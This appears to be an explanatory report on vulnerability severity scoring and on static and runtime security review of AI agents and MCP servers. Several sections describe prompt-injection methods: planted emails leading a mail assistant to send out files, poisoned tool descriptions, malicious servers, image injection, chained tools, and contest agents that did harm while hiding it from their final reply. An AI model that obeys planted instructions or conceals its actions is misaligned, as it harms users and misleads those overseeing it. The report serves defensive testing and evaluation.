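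Together, the personal traits the study examined explained only about 12 percent of the variation in who scored correctly. Years of CVSS experience made no difference, and neither did how well people thought they knew the documentation. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, as did those who correctly answered test questions about the rules. About 30 percent of participants had never read the documents.

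Two earlier studies, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, also found wide differences. In 2015 Holm and Afridi compared CVSS version 2 ratings by 384 people with the official ratings, and 38 percent fell in a different severity band. In 2020 Allodi and colleagues asked 73 security professionals and students to score 30 flaws. Computer science students without security training were the least accurate, but the professionals' scores also varied widely. Unlike Wunder and colleagues, Allodi's team found that accuracy rose with work experience. The team left out the Scope metric because even the designers of CVSS disagreed about it.

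Version 4.0 removed Scope and rewrote User Interaction, so reviewers might score it more consistently. The same laboratory at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg recruited scorers for FAU's *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024), which was due to close in June 2024. But the laboratory's project page, FAU's *Consistency of CVSS*, presents results only for version 3.1, and no other direct replication seems to have appeared.

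### Vendors and the official database

Disagreement also appears in published scores. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, used to add its own CVSS score to CVE records even when the organisation that issued the record had already supplied one. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) compared the two sets of scores up to January 2025. In their main analysis of 43,997 flaws, the scores differed for 26,931, or 61 percent.

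The amount of disagreement depended on who issued the record. Of the 20 largest issuers, Oracle had the vectors that agreed most closely with the NVD's. Vectors from VulDB, a vulnerability database, typically differed from the NVD's on three of the eight metrics. Disagreement was much less common when the NVD had published first. Some issuers may have adopted the NVD's score, in which case the two scores aren't independent judgements.

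Zhang, Massacci and Zhang conclude that vendors who disagree with the NVD tend to score flaws about 1.2 points higher than the NVD does, but their regression doesn't support this. The 1.2 points are the gap between vendors and other kinds of issuer. Adding the regression's constant of −1.5 puts a typical vendor's predicted score slightly below the NVD's.

The study also checked whether each organisation scored consistently, using 159 groups of Microsoft records with identical descriptions, weakness types and products. Microsoft's own vectors differed within 75 of these groups, and the NVD's within 62. Microsoft often reuses standard wording, so some records with identical descriptions may cover different flaws. Analysts who took part in the study also pointed out that two organisations can score the same flaw differently and both be right. For example, a company that ships a program with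 an extra protection switched on can reasonably give a flaw a lower score than the program's original developers would.

The NVD publishes comparisons of individual vendors' CVSS ratings with its own and gives its reasons for each difference. In *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software as of 06/05/2026* (2026), HCL and the NVD agreed on 194 of 320 metric values (60.6 percent) across 40 flaws. HCL often rated Attack Complexity High, and NIST changed it to Low because its analysts could find no condition that would make the attack difficult.

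HCL and NIST rated one flaw in HCL software, CVE-2025-31973, very differently. HCL said that the attack was local, needed high privileges and a user's participation, and caused Low losses. NIST said that it worked over a network, needed neither, and caused High losses. Under the version 3.1 formula, HCL's choices give 4.0 (Medium) and NIST's give 9.8 (Critical). NIST chose Network "due to lack of available Information", and High losses because it found nothing in the record that would limit them. So the gap may come more from a sparse description than from disagreement about the software.

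### EchoLeak, metric by metric

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example of this disagreement over an AI product. Microsoft scored it 9.3 and the NVD scored it 7.5. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists the vectors for both scores.

| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges Required | None | None |
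| User Interaction | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Score | 9.3 Critical | 7.5 High |

The official description is a single sentence, and the only harm it mentions is the disclosure of information. An analyst with only that sentence would have no reason to record a loss of integrity. Microsoft knows how Copilot works internally and may have had good reasons for both of its harsher choices, but the record doesn't give them. The vectors show exactly where the two organisations disagree, but not which is right.

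Readers will see fewer such pairs. On 15 April, NIST (2026) stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the issuer has already provided one, though users can still request one by email. Submissions of new flaws grew by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and NIST couldn't keep up. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, software that the federal government uses and certain critical software, according to The Hacker News (2026). If Microsoft published EchoLeak today, NIST would probably not add a second score to the 9.3.

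When a vulnerability has only one score, readers can easily assume that reviewers agree on it. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang found that 73 percent of issuers typically differed from the NVD on at least one metric. The figure fell to 48 percent when they counted every missing NVD score as agreement, as a casual user of the database might.

### Language models as scorers

Language models could score the growing backlog quickly. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026, first released December 2025) gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 flaws and asked for the eight CVSS 3.1 metrics. The researchers treated the published vectors as correct. GPT-5 was the most accurate model on every metric except Attack Vector, where Gemini 2.5 Flash did better.

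| Metric | Best model (%) | Always choosing the most common category (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 89.4 | 72.7 |
| User Interaction | 89.0 | 63.3 |
| Attack Complexity | 84.7 | 83.9 |
| Integrity | 78.1 | 37.3 |
| Scope | 76.7 | 67.8 |
| Confidentiality | 76.1 | 45.4 |
| Privileges Required | 71.6 | 49.5 |
| Availability | 68.0 | 39.7 |

The 84.7 percent for Attack Complexity is only slightly better than a program that always answered Low would have scored. On the three kinds of loss, the models clearly extracted useful information from the descriptions. GPT-5 averaged 79 percent across the eight metrics. If its errors on different metrics were independent, it would get the whole vector right for only about 15 percent of flaws. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the same vague descriptions.

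The models also tended to fail on the same flaws. All six were wrong about Availability for 28.7 percent of flaws. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened for about 0.4 percent. GPT-5 was wrong about Availability for 32 percent, so when it was wrong, the other five nearly always were too. (The study's matching figure for Attack Complexity, 17.9 percent, is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's error rate of 15.3 percent.)

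Jafarikhah and colleagues trained additional programs to combine the six models' answers, but this raised average accuracy only slightly, from 78.55 percent for GPT-5 alone to 79.54 percent. The largest gain was about three percentage points, on Scope.

For the same reason, a reviewer shouldn't treat agreement among models as confirmation that a score is correct. Six models that were trained on much of the same text and are given the same incomplete description provide closer to one independent judgment than six. If the description doesn't mention that the attacker needs an account, all six may score the flaw as if none is necessary. A single model that gives the same answer every time is no better evidence, because it can make the same mistake each time.

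The published scores are also a questionable standard for judging the models, since vendors and the NVD often disagree. When all six models differ from the published score, that score may be wrong. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang found that the accuracy of models trained on one organisation's scores could drop by 40 percent on another's, which suggests that such models partly learn how a particular organisation scores. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but they still couldn't recover a fact that the description leaves out.

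### Evidence from agents

No published study seems to have asked several reviewers to examine the same agent independently and then compared their findings. The closest is part of the payments study by Aviv and colleagues, which used AIVSS 0.5. Eight people from universities and industry each rated 15 of the 25 threats that the researchers had already written up. The raters chose values for the CVSS 4.0 metrics and the ten agent traits, and the researchers calculated the severity bands.

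Agreement was high. Two raters chose values that led to the same band 92 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works with more than two raters, was 0.80, but with so few threats the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.98. The raters' bands also matched those of the paper's original, single rater in 111 of 120 cases.

This agreement is encouraging, but the task was easier than a real review. The researchers had already found and described the threats and settled the system's design, and all the raters had practised on two examples. The agreement is also about bands, and raters can reach the same band while disagreeing about the metrics. Version 0.5 averages the CVSS score with the trait sum, so one rater's higher choice on one item can cancel a lower choice on another. The same raters might agree less under version 0.8, where half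 a point on one trait can move the mail assistant into another band.

Reviewers of a real agent also have to find the flaws and decide which ones to count separately. Results from ordinary software suggest that they would disagree considerably, particularly about the mail assistant. Its score depends on whether a routine request counts as user interaction and where one system ends and another begins, the questions on which experienced CVSS users disagreed most.

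### Why people still use CVSS, and what might help

Most of the people in Wunder and colleagues' study knew about these problems and still valued CVSS. About three quarters agreed that it is useful, and over 70 percent wanted to keep using it, although almost half said it was too inconsistent. The study recruited only current users, so it missed anyone who had given up on CVSS. Still, the participants had sensible reasons for valuing it. CVSS gives companies and their customers a common language, and its questions make scorers consider things they might otherwise skip. One participant liked CVSS "for the questions it asks" but disliked the scoring.

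The evidence on training is weak. People who had taken FIRST's online courses did no better in the study, but only 11 of the 196 had taken the course for version 3.1, too few to show much. People who consulted the documentation tended to do better, though this may be because careful people are more likely to consult it. The practice examples in Aviv and colleagues' study may have helped, but the study had no comparison group without them. After several meetings on User Interaction alone, FIRST's CVSS group is extending its published FAQ to cover differences in scoring.

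Assessors can also disagree when they use a detailed rubric. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used written rules to rate the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 60 percent of cases and were within one level of each other in 97 percent. Kappa was 0.58 with partial credit for near misses and 0.73 with a more generous form of credit.

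Most of their disagreements arose when a project's documentation described a safeguard but the assessors could find no file that showed it in operation. For example, a project might be documented as scanning its code for vulnerabilities but have nothing to stop a release if the scan fails. Two reviewers of the mail assistant could likewise disagree about whether to give credit if, according to its manual, it asks before sending attachments, but its permission gate contained no such check. The assessors settled such cases by choosing the lower rating, and the paper recommends asking for more specific evidence that a safeguard is in force.

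## What can a reviewer learn from the code without running the agent?

Two reviewers who score the mail assistant differently can at least read the same code. A scanner can also check thousands of files without a mailbox, a password or a test environment. Static analysis is good at showing what an agent has permission to do, but much weaker at showing which of those actions an attacker could trigger.

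### From the model's reply to a shell command

Suppose the mail assistant has a tool that turns PDF attachments into plain text:

```python
def convert(path):
    subprocess.run("pdftotext " + path, shell=True)

reply = model.complete(prompt)
convert(parse(reply)["path"])
```

The last two lines get a reply from the model, extract a file path from it and pass the path to `convert`. That function joins the path to a command and passes the result to the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. A shell treats some punctuation as the end of one command and the start of another, so a crafted path can make it run a second, unintended command. The model generates the path after reading strangers' messages, so a stranger has some influence over the path.

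Pattern matching compares code with a list of risky patterns. One common pattern, a call to `subprocess.run` with `shell=True` and text that isn't fixed in advance, matches the second line here. But it would also match if the path came from the developer's own settings file, and it would miss the same mistake in a library function that isn't on the list.

Data-flow tracing follows a value through the code. The scanner has a list of *sources*, where untrusted data enters, and a list of *sinks*, where such data can do harm. It reports any route from a source to a sink that doesn't pass through a recognised check. In the fragment, the route runs from the model's reply through the parser and into the shell.

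The tracer finds this route only if `model.complete` is on its list of sources. General tools mostly use lists written for web applications, where untrusted text arrives in a browser request. The fragment contains no such request, so the trace never starts. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) note in *AGENT AUDIT* that three widely used scanners, Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, don't treat model output as a source. Zhang and colleagues, who drew the STRIDE diagram of OpenClaw, argue that a list for agents also needs to include retrieved documents, tool results, stored memories and skill descriptions.

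A longer list gives the scanner many more routes to examine, because almost everything an agent does follows from model output. The scanner also has to recognise the checks along those routes. The developer can easily fix the fragment, however, by passing the program's name and the path as separate items, so that the shell never interprets the path.

### ClawAudit: better recall, many false alarms

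Zhang and colleagues turned their diagram into a set of scanning rules called ClawAudit, which they tested in June 2026. They kept four of the six STRIDE threats, leaving out denial of service because a program usually has to run before resource exhaustion is visible, and repudiation because it concerns the integrity of logs. They split tampering in two because a check that cleans text entering a prompt doesn't protect an argument passed to a shell.

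| Category | STRIDE threat | Example | Semgrep rules | CodeQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Tampering | Outside text contaminates the memory | 3 | 4 |
| Tool and skill execution | Tampering | Model output becomes part of a command | 5 | 3 |
| Permission and isolation | Elevation of privilege | A tool reaches files outside its folder | 14 | 12 |
| Network and communication | Information disclosure | Passwords end up in logs | 13 | 7 |
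| Authentication and authorisation | Spoofing | Nothing checks who is making a request | 9 | 4 |

There are 47 Semgrep rules, including three extra rules for web pages, and 30 CodeQL queries. Semgrep matches patterns in the structure of the code. CodeQL turns the program into a database, so a query can determine, for example, whether a function that opens a file also calls a check anywhere.

Prompt handling, where the mail assistant's flaw begins, has the fewest rules of the five categories. One of these rules detects folder names pasted into the developer's instructions by matching variable names such as `workspaceDir`, so it wouldn't flag forty message bodies.

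The test used advisories, which are public notices of flaws, from the OpenClaw project. Zhang and colleagues collected 602 and dropped those whose fix they couldn't recover or whose files the scanners couldn't read, which left 446. For each one, they scanned the files that the fix changed, in the version just before it. They wrote the rules from the 229 advisories published before 1 April 2026 and ran them once on the 217 published later.

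| Scanner | Recall with general rules | Recall with ClawAudit added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% (47 of 217) | 66.8% (145 of 217) |
| CodeQL | 13.8% (30 of 217) | 75.1% (163 of 217) |

Recall on the older advisories was within four percentage points of these figures, so the rules were not simply fitted to old cases. They worked best on flaws with a recognisable code pattern. ClawAudit's rules found 13 of the 15 flaws in which the agent follows a link to a file it shouldn't touch, while Semgrep's general rules found none. Incomplete blocklists were much harder to detect, because a list with a missing entry looks like a correct one.

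The recall figures are generous because an advisory counted as found if the scanner flagged anything in any file that the fix had changed, even a different problem on a different line. Scanning the fixed versions of these files would show how many of the hits depended on the flaw, but the benchmark doesn't include them.

On the full, current OpenClaw code of 16,433 files, Semgrep produced 3,473 findings and CodeQL 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 from each and judged three real in each set, a precision of 12 percent. With only 50 findings checked, the true figure could plausibly be from about 5 to 24 percent. The reviewer counted a finding as real if the code matched the pattern the rule describes, which doesn't show that an attacker could exploit it.

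Sorting the Semgrep list at five minutes per finding would take about 290 hours and, at 12 percent precision, yield roughly 420 real findings. Most of the rules rely on a variable's name as a sign of whether an attacker controls it, and they often miss checks in other files. All six real findings in the sample came from narrow rules, while the broad rules that fired most often produced none. A team short of time could reasonably start with the narrow rules.

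Full data-flow tracing was hard to use instead, because 21 of CodeQL's 104 general queries, including the one for command injection, each failed to finish within four hours on the whole program. Running the program can remove many false alarms. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) combined data-flow tracing with a runtime check and raised no false alarms on its benign MCP servers, though it missed types of flaw it had no model for, such as SQL injection.

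### Harmless tools that do harm together

Some flaws come from the way functions can be combined. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones. The second tool checks only the text of the command, not the contents of any file it runs, so an attacker can save a forbidden command in a file with the first tool and run the file with the second. A conventional tracer finds no route between the tools because neither calls the other. They are connected only when a model or a user calls one after the other.

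Their scanner, SCAN-MCP, looks for such combinations in five steps:

1. It locates the code behind each tool, with a language model proposing matches and ordinary code checking them.
2. The model lists where untrusted data enters each tool and which sensitive operations the tool performs.
3. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model judges whether the first could supply data to the second or prepare the way for it.
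4. Ordinary code keeps sequences of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input and end in a sensitive operation.
5. The model drafts a demonstration and states what effect it should have, such as creating a particular file.

Zha and colleagues ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. It produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31 percent) involved combinations of tools. The reports are unconfirmed and don't show how common such flaws are.

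The better evidence comes from a sample of 100 servers, for which analysts tested all 150 reports on an isolated machine. They reproduced the stated effect for 105 of the 130 reports about single tools and 19 of the 20 about combinations, or 124 in all (83 percent). For each of the 19, they also ran the last tool alone from the same starting state, and the effect never appeared, so the harm did depend on the combination. But the 19 came from only nine servers. None of the sampled combinations came from a server with 50 or more tools, although such servers account for 31 percent of the combination reports in the full set.

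SCAN-MCP's filters make it more precise, but they also discard some real flaws. Without them, it produced 519 reports on the same servers, of which analysts confirmed 168. The filters removed 325 reports that analysts could not confirm and 44 that were correct. The number of flaws that both versions missed is unknown.

The analysts called the tools directly, following the steps and inputs that SCAN-MCP's model had drafted. A confirmed report therefore shows that the server allows the harmful sequence, but not that an agent would carry it out after reading a hostile message. SCAN-MCP also analyzes one server at a time, so it would never pair the mail assistant's file search with its send tool if they came from different servers.

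### Agent Audit and mcp-sec-audit

Agent Audit, the scanner that Zhang, Nian and Zhao built, looks for flaws in Python agent code and its settings. It traces data inside tool functions, searches for exposed passwords and keys, and checks MCP configuration files for problems such as access to too many folders. It should flag the `convert` function if the developer has marked it as a tool. However, it doesn't trace data from one function to another, so it would probably flag `convert` even if the developer made the path safe before calling it.

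The other scanner, mcp-sec-audit, looks for capabilities instead of flaws. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes how it searches Python code and tool descriptions for keywords that suggest a server can write files, run commands or use the network. The risk score is a weighted sum of the capabilities it finds. The mail assistant's send tool would count as a capability whether or not it asked for approval. An optional second stage runs the server in a sandbox, sends it test inputs and records what it does.

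| | Agent Audit | mcp-sec-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Test material | 22 samples with 42 known flaws | 9 deliberately vulnerable servers and 491 samples of malicious tool descriptions |
| Result from reading | 40 flaws found, 6 false alarms | 2 of 9 servers and 367 of 491 samples detected |
| Result from running | Not part of the test | 9 of 9 servers detected |
| Main gap | Routes between functions | JavaScript code |

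Agent Audit did far better than Semgrep, which found 10 of the 42 flaws, and Bandit, which found 11. But the same team wrote both Agent Audit and the test. Ten of the flaws were in MCP settings, which Semgrep didn't cover, and another 12 were exposed credentials.

Agent Audit's precision of 87 percent isn't comparable to ClawAudit's 12 percent. Most of Agent Audit's samples were included because they contained flaws. In a large working program, nearly all the code is harmless, so even a scanner that rarely flags harmless lines can produce more false alarms than real findings.

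Seven of the nine servers in the mcp-sec-audit test were written in JavaScript, which the tool's static stage can't analyse. It gave all seven a score of 0, which a reader could easily mistake for a clean result. The sandbox stage detected every server, but it gave the same score, 60.7, to five servers with quite different flaws, from prompt injection to outdated packages. The test included no safe servers, so it doesn't show whether a score of 60.7 indicates a flaw. mcp-sec-audit also rated 92 percent of the malicious tool description samples Low.

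### A risk score with nothing running

Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, went a step further and calculated risk scores from static findings alone. They scanned 222 popular Python MCP servers and matched each finding to a weakness type in the CWE catalogue. They then looked up related attacks in CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, and multiplied five numbers:

- Weakness score = likelihood of attack × likelihood of exploit × stages of introduction × typical severity × number of consequences

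Path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder, scores 3 × 3 × 1 × 5 × 3 = 135. The paper rescales scores so that the worst weakness type gets 100, which turns 135 into 33.3.

A server's score combines a kind of average of its weakness scores, which gives extra weight to high ones, with the number of findings:

- Server score = root mean square of the weakness scores × log₁₀(number of findings + 1)

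A server with 99 findings, all for path traversal, would get 33.3 × 2 = 66.6. Finally, Kumar and colleagues took the logarithm of each score and rescaled the results so that the lowest server scored 0 and the highest 100. Of the 191 servers with findings, they labelled 47.6 percent High and 18.3 percent Very High. These labels are relative, so adding one extremely bad server to the set would lower the others' scores without any change to their code.

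Several of the inputs are assumptions:

- **Likelihood.** The CWE catalogue has no likelihood of exploit for 76 percent of the weaknesses, and CAPEC has no likelihood of attack for 44 percent of its patterns. When one value was missing, the team copied the other. The formula then multiplies the two, so it counts a single generic estimate twice.
- **Stages of introduction.** This is the number of points in a product's development at which the mistake could arise. It raises the likelihood score, although it has little to do with whether anyone will exploit a mistake that is already in the code.
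- **Severity and consequences.** Both come from general descriptions of the weakness or attack and take no account of what the server holds.
- **Missing entries.** The team filled in five of the 51 weakness types by hand, mostly with values from related types.

The weakness type closest to prompt injection, in which a program uses its own privileges on an attacker's behalf, scores only 5 out of 100. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it can still be important, because the harm depends on what the server can reach.

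They also describe "exploit chains" based on weaknesses that occur in the same server. For example, 87 percent of servers with a weakness in their tools also had one in access control or communication. But at least 81 percent of all servers with findings had a weakness in access control or communication, so the overlap is about what chance would produce. Unlike Zha and colleagues, they did not check whether one weakness leads to the other.

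### Do scanners agree with one another?

Running several scanners and comparing the results would help if the scanners made different mistakes. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub. VirusTotal combines about 70 antivirus engines, the second scanner matches patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model to help judge whether a skill asks for too much power. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82 percent were flagged by only one, and 468 skills were flagged by all three. Agreement between each pair of scanners was barely better than chance, with kappa between 0.045 and 0.082.

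Much of this disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review labeled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 73 percent and SkillSpector 7 percent. Of the 25,504 skills labeled suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 13 percent and SkillSpector 75 percent. These figures don't measure the scanners' accuracy, because the review is a language model's verdict that takes their results into account.

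Some of the disagreement between scanners is only about what to call the same finding. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Threat?*, translated the reports of several scanners into one set of attack mechanisms. About 80 percent of the mechanisms reported for 386 marketplace skills were reported by only one scanner, as were 82 percent for 317 malicious skills. But in one malicious skill, Cisco's scanner classified an installation command as a supply chain attack, while another scanner, Caterpillar, classified the same command as data theft, and the comparison counts the two labels as different mechanisms.

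In other cases the verdicts do conflict. One voice-message skill passes an access token to a script in a way that could expose it. Snyk's scanner rated this High and recommended blocking the skill. SkillSpector passed the skill with a Medium warning about a different issue, and two more scanners passed it without flagging the token.

A skill that passes every scanner may still deserve a flag. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners' results with a reference set of 276 judged cases. Recall ranged from 22 to 61 percent and precision from 51 to 75 percent. After weighting, about 24 percent of the skills that no scanner had flagged deserved a flag. The result depends on the reference judgements, and *Context Matters* (2026) treats scanner results only as alerts because the field has no reliable set of known malicious skills.

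Zha and colleagues ran five scanners on the same 100 MCP servers and tested the scanners' reports in a sandbox, which gave them a firmer basis for comparison.

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| A.I.G, from Tencent | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| mcp-scanner, from Cisco | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A language model alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

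Even the confirmed findings overlapped little. SCAN-MCP and A.I.G both found 27 of the confirmed flaws in single tools, while SCAN-MCP alone found another 78 and A.I.G alone another 43. A reviewer who used only SCAN-MCP, the more precise scanner, would have missed those 43.

### What the mail assistant's code would show

| Property | Visible in the code? | What the reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|
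| Permissions | Yes | The assistant can read the mailbox and shared drive and write to any address |
| Missing approval step | Yes | No check stands between the model's command and the send tool |
| Reachability | Partly | A route exists from a stranger's message to the send tool, but a filter elsewhere may block it |
| Tool combinations | Partly | File search and sending could work together, if the reviewer has the code for both |
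| The model's response to hostile text | No | Nothing about how often it would obey |
| Live configuration | No | Only the default settings and any files supplied for the review |
| Remote tools that change later | No | At most, what they did on the day of the review |

Required permissions are the easiest thing to establish from the code. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) used the source code of MCP servers to list the permissions each server needs, and sent 96 of these lists to the servers' developers. Those who replied confirmed 80.9 percent of the lists as correct without changes. Such a list shows what a server needs, which may be much less than what its owner has allowed.

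A reviewer can see that the approval step is missing if they have all the code that a send command passes through. A check in another file is easy to overlook, as ClawAudit's false alarms show. Hidden behaviour is even harder to find. Bühler and colleagues reproduce code from a map server that assembles a hostile network address from a series of numbers, so a search for suspicious addresses would not find it.

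The source code doesn't show the live configuration either. The law firm may have switched on approval for attachments, or given the assistant an account that can open every client's folder.

A remote tool can also change after the reviewer has approved it. Bühler and colleagues describe a weather tool whose description changes after its third use to include an instruction to look for secret keys. A careful reader might find the code for such a change if it is in the package under review. But if another company runs the mail server, that company can change the tool at any time without changing the mail assistant's own code.

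## What does running the agent reveal, and what can it still miss?

A reviewer can learn from the mail assistant's code that a stranger's message has a route to the send tool, but not how often the model would act on such a message. Running the assistant shows how often it acts on the messages the tester tries. That rate can vary greatly with the attacker's skill, the number of attempts and the model behind the assistant.

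### A test of the mail assistant

A runtime test could go like this:

1. The tester sets up an isolated copy of the assistant with the same model, instructions, tools and permissions as the law firm's. The mailbox and shared drive hold invented documents, and a dummy mail server records outgoing messages without delivering them.
2. The tester puts a random string in one file on the drive. The attack succeeds if that string appears in a message to an outside address.
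3. The tester adds one message with planted instructions to forty ordinary ones, then asks the assistant to go through the new mail.
4. A log records everything that enters the prompt, every tool call with its arguments, and every result.
5. The tester restores the copy to its starting state, including its memory, and repeats the run many times with this message and others. Some runs contain no planted message, in case the assistant sends the file by mistake.

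The random string lets a simple program check whether the attack worked. The program can miss a leak, however, if the assistant summarises the file instead of attaching it, so someone should also read a sample of the outgoing messages.

An agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply gave no sign of it. Participants managed this thousands of times. In one scenario, the agent marked an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

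The log also shows where a failed attack stopped. The model may have ignored the planted text, or the permission gate may have blocked its attempt to send the file. The owner needs to know which, because in the second case the gate is the only thing protecting the file.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the harmful outcome. To compare two versions of the mail assistant, a tester has to keep the model version, its settings, the standing instructions, the tools, the permissions and the planted messages the same. The number of attempts and the definition of success must also stay the same.

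The contest shows how much the counting method matters. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran it with support from several AI developers and the UK government. Over about three weeks, 464 people made roughly 272,000 attempted attacks against 13 models, whose names the organisers hid. Afterwards, the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model.

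| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
| Replayed attacks that succeeded | 2.5% | 45% |

Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5 percent of attempts, but people still broke it in a third of the scenarios. A vendor and a critic could therefore describe the same results very differently, and both be truthful. The share of scenarios broken depends on how long people kept trying, which here was about 12,000 attempts.

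The first figure is also lower because it counts only attempts in which the harm is hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. A leak harms the law firm even if the assistant openly mentions it afterwards.

### The arithmetic of repetition

If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

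- 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5 percent chance per attempt, 20 attempts give 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64 percent.

| Success rate per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A stranger can easily send the mail assistant a hundred messages, so an attack that rarely works on a single attempt could still succeed at least once.

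An attack can also fail in every test run and still be a real risk. If it never succeeds in *n* independent runs, the upper limit on its success rate, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, unless *n* is very small. Zero successes in 100 runs therefore allows a true rate of about 3 percent, and at that rate, 20 messages would have a 46 percent chance of getting a file out. For zero successes in five runs, the exact limit is 45 percent.

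These calculations fail when attempts aren't independent, which is often the case with agents. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested five harmful tasks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57 percent on a single attempt and 80 percent after 25 attempts at each task. If each attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded.

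Some tasks worked far more often than the average and others far less. In the extreme case, one planted message always works and another never does, so the average is 50 percent however many times each is repeated. A tester who runs one message 1,000 times therefore learns a lot about that message but little about whether another would work.

Attempts can also affect one another. An attacker who can see failures will improve the message and raise the success rate, while a user who notices something odd may block the sender and lower it. If the assistant's memory carries over between attempts, the rate could move either way. In the contest, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked, though part of that growth came from people reusing a successful template.

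### Live attacks after the code is fixed

Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, tested the same agents before and after repairing their code. They built three workflows, for email, confidential documents and cryptocurrency, and deliberately built common mistakes into the MCP servers, such as accepting any destination address. They attacked the workflows through four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and two smaller ones. An attack counted as successful only if the log connected the attacker's input to a leak or an unauthorised action.

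| Attack family | What the attacker controls | Completed runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | The description of a tool | 860 | 22.6% |
| Puppet server | A malicious MCP server | 863 | 34.5% |
| Image injection | Text inside an image | 856 | 38.7% |
| All | | 2,579 | 31.9% |

The 31.9 percent figure comes from servers with deliberate flaws and models that are now old, so it is a poor guide to how often attacks would work on a current product. The comparisons within the study are more useful. Attacks that combined several steps succeeded less often than simple ones (27.3 percent against 36.5 percent), probably because each extra step added a chance of failure.

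Hao and Tan repaired the servers with lists of permitted destinations, checks on sensitive inputs and better logs, adding 27 lines of code on average. Their code scanner had reported 29 findings before the repairs and reported none afterwards. Live attacks gave a less tidy result:

| Workflow | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Email | 33.3% | 0% |
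| Documents | 8.3% | 25.0% |

Each comparison uses only a few dozen runs, so the rise in the document workflow could be chance. The cryptocurrency result is harder to dismiss, because half of the attacks still worked on a server where the static scan had found no problems. The scanner's rules covered four of the study's six types of mistake. The other two, passing private data from one tool to another and letting text in an image control a tool, can be seen only when data moves through a running agent.

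The clean report also depended on the choice of scanner. A second static check, based on a structured inventory of each server's tools, still reported 16 findings after the repairs, down from 27.

In a separate small test, the attacker hid a destination in an image. Before the repairs, the agent posted to that destination in all five runs. After the repairs, it still read the image and posted its message every time, but never to the attacker's destination. Testers should record whether the agent still completes its task, because a count of successful attacks would be the same if a repair had broken the posting tool.

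### What reading and running can each see

Tencent's security laboratory makes A.I.G, one of the scanners that Zha and colleagues compared. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the full framework, which has different tests for infrastructure, tools, agent behaviour and the underlying model. A.I.G can examine an MCP server in two ways, and a language model directs both.

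| | Static mode | Dynamic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Source code | A running server |
| What it can examine | How the code handles data, including code that no test would reach | Tool names, descriptions and input formats, and the results of calling the tools |
| Evidence for a finding | A chain of reasoning about the code | A harmful response from a tool |
| What it can't see | What a remote server does today | The code behind the tools |

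Dynamic mode is useful when another company runs the mail server and won't share its code. It could also catch a tool description that has changed since the last review. Static mode is better suited to finding a password in the source code or a dangerous function that runs only once a year. Yang and colleagues plausibly call the modes complementary, but they don't report how many flaws each one found on the same servers, so we don't know how much a reviewer gains by adding a second mode.

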